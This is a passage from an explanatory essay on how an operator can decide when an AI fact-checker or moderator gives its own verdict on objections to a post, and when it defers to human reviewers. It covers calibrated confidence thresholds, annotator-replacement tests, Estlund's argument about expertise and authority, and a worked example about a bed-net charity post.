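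Nobody will ever review most doubted posts, so when an AI declines to give a verdict, the answer is often "unresolved". Suppose this answer has a loss of 20, because readers remain unsure about a claim that someone could have settled. The AI should then publish a verdict only when p is above 0.80. The lack of a human reviewer doesn't justify publishing a verdict that has a 60% chance of being right.

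Chow's rule assumes that the machine's probabilities are accurate. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to set the threshold without trusting a model's stated confidence. Their AI judges compared pairs of texts, such as two summaries of the same post, to choose the one that most people preferred. The method needs a few hundred examples that people have labelled. It starts with a high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the examples above it. It then lowers the threshold step by step, and stops before the disagreement rate could plausibly exceed the user's limit.

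The method defines "plausibly" using an upper bound on the true disagreement rate that holds with 90% confidence. If the judge disagrees with people on 5 of 100 examples, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 9%. That bound satisfies a user who wants at least 90% agreement. With 6 disagreements, the bound rises above 10%, so the threshold is too low.

On summaries, Jung and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The procedure met the target in 90.8% of the runs, close to the mathematically guaranteed rate, and gave a verdict on 55.7% of the cases. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 90% covered 89.6% of the cases but met the target in only 42.0% of the runs.

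The procedure also saves money because a small model judges each case first and passes it to a larger one only if its confidence is too low. More than half of the verdicts on summaries came from models cheaper than GPT-4. If no model is confident enough, the case gets no verdict. An operator could send these cases to people, as Jain and colleagues did with the sentences on which their AI fact-checker was unsure.

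The guarantee covers only the average across accepted cases, but the expected-cost rule has to be applied to each kind of case. An AI can therefore meet its overall target while being right about only half of the objections that concern recent events, and those objections should go to a human reviewer. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled examples, so a threshold based on last year's posts may not meet the target during a war or an election.

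When confidence is low, an operator can also have the AI look for more evidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fact-checker that measures confidence in two ways and uses the result to decide how to search.

The system calculates certainty from the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false". If these are 0.80 and 0.15, certainty is the difference, 0.65. When the two most likely tokens express the same verdict, certainty is 1. To measure consistency, the system prompts the model to explain the claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false. A separate model then scores how much the explanations contradict each other. For example, a model that has learned the capital of Australia will name Canberra in both explanations of the claim that the capital is Sydney.

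| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answers from memory |
| High | Low | Searches for the point on which the explanations conflict |
| Low | High | Works out what information is missing and searches for it |
| Low | Low | Searches repeatedly until it has enough evidence |

Combining the two measures calibrated confidence better than asking the model how confident it was. On a set of scientific claims, the average gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence and its accuracy fell from about 24 percentage points to 13. On claims that require several facts, GPT-4o's F1 score for false claims was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for a similar system that used stated confidence.

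A gap of 13 points is still large enough to reverse a decision. An operator with a threshold of 0.86 would automate at a confidence of 0.90, but would want human review if the true figure were 0.77. More seriously, a model trained on data that presents the bed-net trial as sound may repeat that answer consistently and with high confidence, so the system would skip the search and never find the retraction. An operator could avoid this by requiring a search for every claim about a recent event or a source's current status. Wang and colleagues intend their system to assist human decisions, not replace them.

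### Tests for replacing annotators

Both p and e require a standard of correctness. The journal's notice provides one for a retraction, but researchers usually have only other people's labels for whether an objection matters. They therefore test whether an AI agrees with a group of people as closely as the group's members do.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed such a test for researchers who want to replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 items that they have labelled:

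1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, check whether the AI or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the AI does at least as well as the annotator, after an allowance for the cost of human work.
4. Repeat for every annotator, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the AI if it wins against at least half of them.

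Suppose annotators label 100 objections, and the researcher checks whether the AI or one annotator, Anna, agrees better with the rest. Anna agrees better on 22 objections, the AI on 18, and they tie on 60. Anna is therefore at least as good as the AI on 82 objections, and the AI is at least as good as Anna on 78. The difference in proportions is 0.04, well within the 0.20 that Calderon and colleagues allow for expert annotators, so the AI wins against Anna even though she did slightly better.

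The allowance works roughly like h/C in the expected-cost rule, but Calderon and colleagues base it on the annotators' expertise rather than the harm an error would cause. With a review cost of 4 and an error cost of 100, a comparable allowance would be 0.04, and the AI would not win. A platform that labels people's posts should therefore not copy an allowance meant for research data.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompting method. Results often varied within a dataset. When rating images of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on features involving colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. An AI might likewise pass on objections to arithmetic but fail on objections about relevance, so an operator should test each kind separately.

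*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people label different items, as on Community Notes. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's label, and checks whether agreement falls by more than 10% of the disagreement among people. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by at most 0.04 when the AI is included.

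The newer models in this study still failed most of the time. With a standard prompt, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35.3%). With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95 (47.3%). With the standard prompt, every judge passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about persuasion, where replacing one human label cut agreement from 0.31 to between 0.01 and 0.18. Judging critiques is probably more like judging persuasion than reading restaurant reviews, although a judge of legitimacy should not always favor the critiques that people find persuasive.

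Human labels are a weak standard for that reason. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's label. If most annotators have not heard that a journal retracted the bed-net trial, an AI that correctly accounts for the retraction will score lower. Omar and colleagues also found in simulations that when two groups hold different views, an AI can pass by following the larger group, even if it ignores the smaller one. When people barely agree, an AI that answers at random can pass, so they recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

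Professional fact-checkers disagree often enough for these problems to matter. But one dataset, made up of pictures of everyday objects and animals, had independently known answers, so Omar and colleagues could compare their test with actual accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test can therefore identify a good substitute when people are mostly right. An operator that judges posts should still use documents as the standard wherever they exist, and keep human labels for questions that no document answers.

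### Objections that accuracy does not answer

Even if an AI passes all these tests and makes fewer mistakes than any available reviewer, an author whose post it has hidden can still ask what gives it the right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund raises a similar question about government in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them authority. He calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy.

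Even if an AI judges posts best, we need a further premise connecting knowledge with authority to conclude that it should decide. Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if reasonable people could generally accept the claim to expertise. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he considers giving economists more votes. He thinks the proposal fails because some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, even if they do. Reasonable people can also doubt that a model built and instructed by one company is a fair judge of political posts.

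In a 2006 exchange in Cato Unbound, Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* that majorities boss people around too, often without knowing better. Estlund answered in *On Bosses* that legitimate bosses can exist, but that "because I know best" is not enough to make a boss legitimate. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, Caplan objected that knowing best is still a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's requirement comes close to assuming that democracy is right. His point also applies to human raters. When one side's votes keep an accurate correction off a post, readers may reasonably wonder why those raters should have the last word.

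*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of Estlund's view, argues that his objection does not rule out every form of government by experts. It also gives a different reason why greater expertise may not justify greater authority: the available options can depend on who decides. For example, a panel of users might be able to offer a correction that both sides accept when no AI could.

*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's instructions justify obedience only if people can identify what the instructions require more easily than they can assess the reasons behind them. A reader who can't follow a statistical argument may still understand a published error rate, so deferring to a tested AI on that argument could make sense. But if people disagree about which expert to trust, no expert has authority over all of them. On X, Republicans tend to ask Grok and Democrats tend to ask Perplexity,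 so neither bot is well placed to settle a political dispute between the two groups.

How much authority an AI needs depends on the effect of its verdict. Someone who asks a chatbot a question in private can ignore the answer. A label on a post imposes more on the post's author, who can't remove it, and hiding the post imposes still more. Estlund's argument is about enforcement, so it applies most strongly when a platform hides a post and hardly at all when an AI gives advice.

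Consent can also supply the missing premise. Estlund notes that most people never consented to their government's authority, whereas people do agree to a platform's terms when they join. This consent is weak if few of them read the terms and leaving would mean losing their audience. If the bed-net charity has no account, it hasn't agreed to the terms at all. The best case is a dispute in which both sides agree beforehand to accept an AI's verdict on a stated question, as they might with a human arbitrator. Members of a small forum could also vote to adopt an AI moderator and vote again after six months.

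Another objection is that nobody can hold an AI accountable, because switching off a model, unlike firing a moderator, punishes nobody. Defenders can reply that the operator should answer for the verdicts, which requires a named person with the power to reverse them. If the operator also had to compensate people for serious mistakes, the harm to the charity would cost the platform money, giving it a reason to use the threshold of 0.86 instead of 0.70.

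The rule is harder to apply to disputes over values, because p has no clear meaning when a question has no correct answer that evidence could establish. A researcher can measure how often the AI agrees with a majority, but that treats a disagreement about values as a poll of whoever supplied the labels. Human moderators decide such questions every day and are no more "correct" than an AI would be, but a community can choose its moderators and argue with them about values. It can also debate and adopt a rule, such as "do not use appeals for one charity to promote another", and let an AI apply it. The people who write the rule then make the value judgement, and the AI only has to decide whether a comment falls under it.

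### The four bed-net objections

An operator should decide separately for each objection to the bed-net post whether to automate the verdict. The probabilities below are invented. An error counts as a loss of 100, a review as a loss of 4, and an answer of "unresolved" as a loss of 20. The reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, or 40% when there are no delivery records to consult.

| Objection | Chance the AI is right | Cost of AI verdict | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
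|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 97% | 3 | 14 | AI verdict |
| Retraction, from memory | 50% | 50 | 14 | Review |
| Retraction, with the journal's notice | 98% | 2 | 14 | AI verdict |
| Government nets, reviewer has delivery records | 60% | 40 | 14 | Review |
| Government nets, no records | 60% | 40 | 44 | "Unresolved" |
| Money should go to animals | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Outside the rule |

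The AI can judge the diminishing-returns objection without a human, because the post contains everything it needs. It should conclude only that the post has not shown that another $2 million would avert 500 deaths, because it is much less likely to be right about how many deaths the money would actually avert.

For the retraction, a search helps more than a better model. Once the AI has found the journal's notice and matched it to the cited trial, its 98% also passes the 95% threshold for cases where a false accusation is especially harmful. If the search finds no notice, the AI should say where it looked and either leave the question unresolved or pass it to a reviewer, since a failed search does not show that the trial has not been retracted.

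The case of the government's nets shows why the operator needs a third option, which is to tell readers that nobody has found out how many households received nets. Without delivery records, the AI's guess would do slightly less harm than the reviewer's, so a choice between the two would favour automation. But either guess would do more harm than telling readers the number is unknown. If the ministry later publishes its records, the AI may be able to read them and settle the question without a reviewer.

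The animals objection is not suitable for an automatic verdict, whatever the probability. An AI can check the relevant facts and ask the critic how many hens' suffering would outweigh one child's death, but the donors have to decide whether they agree with the critic's answer.
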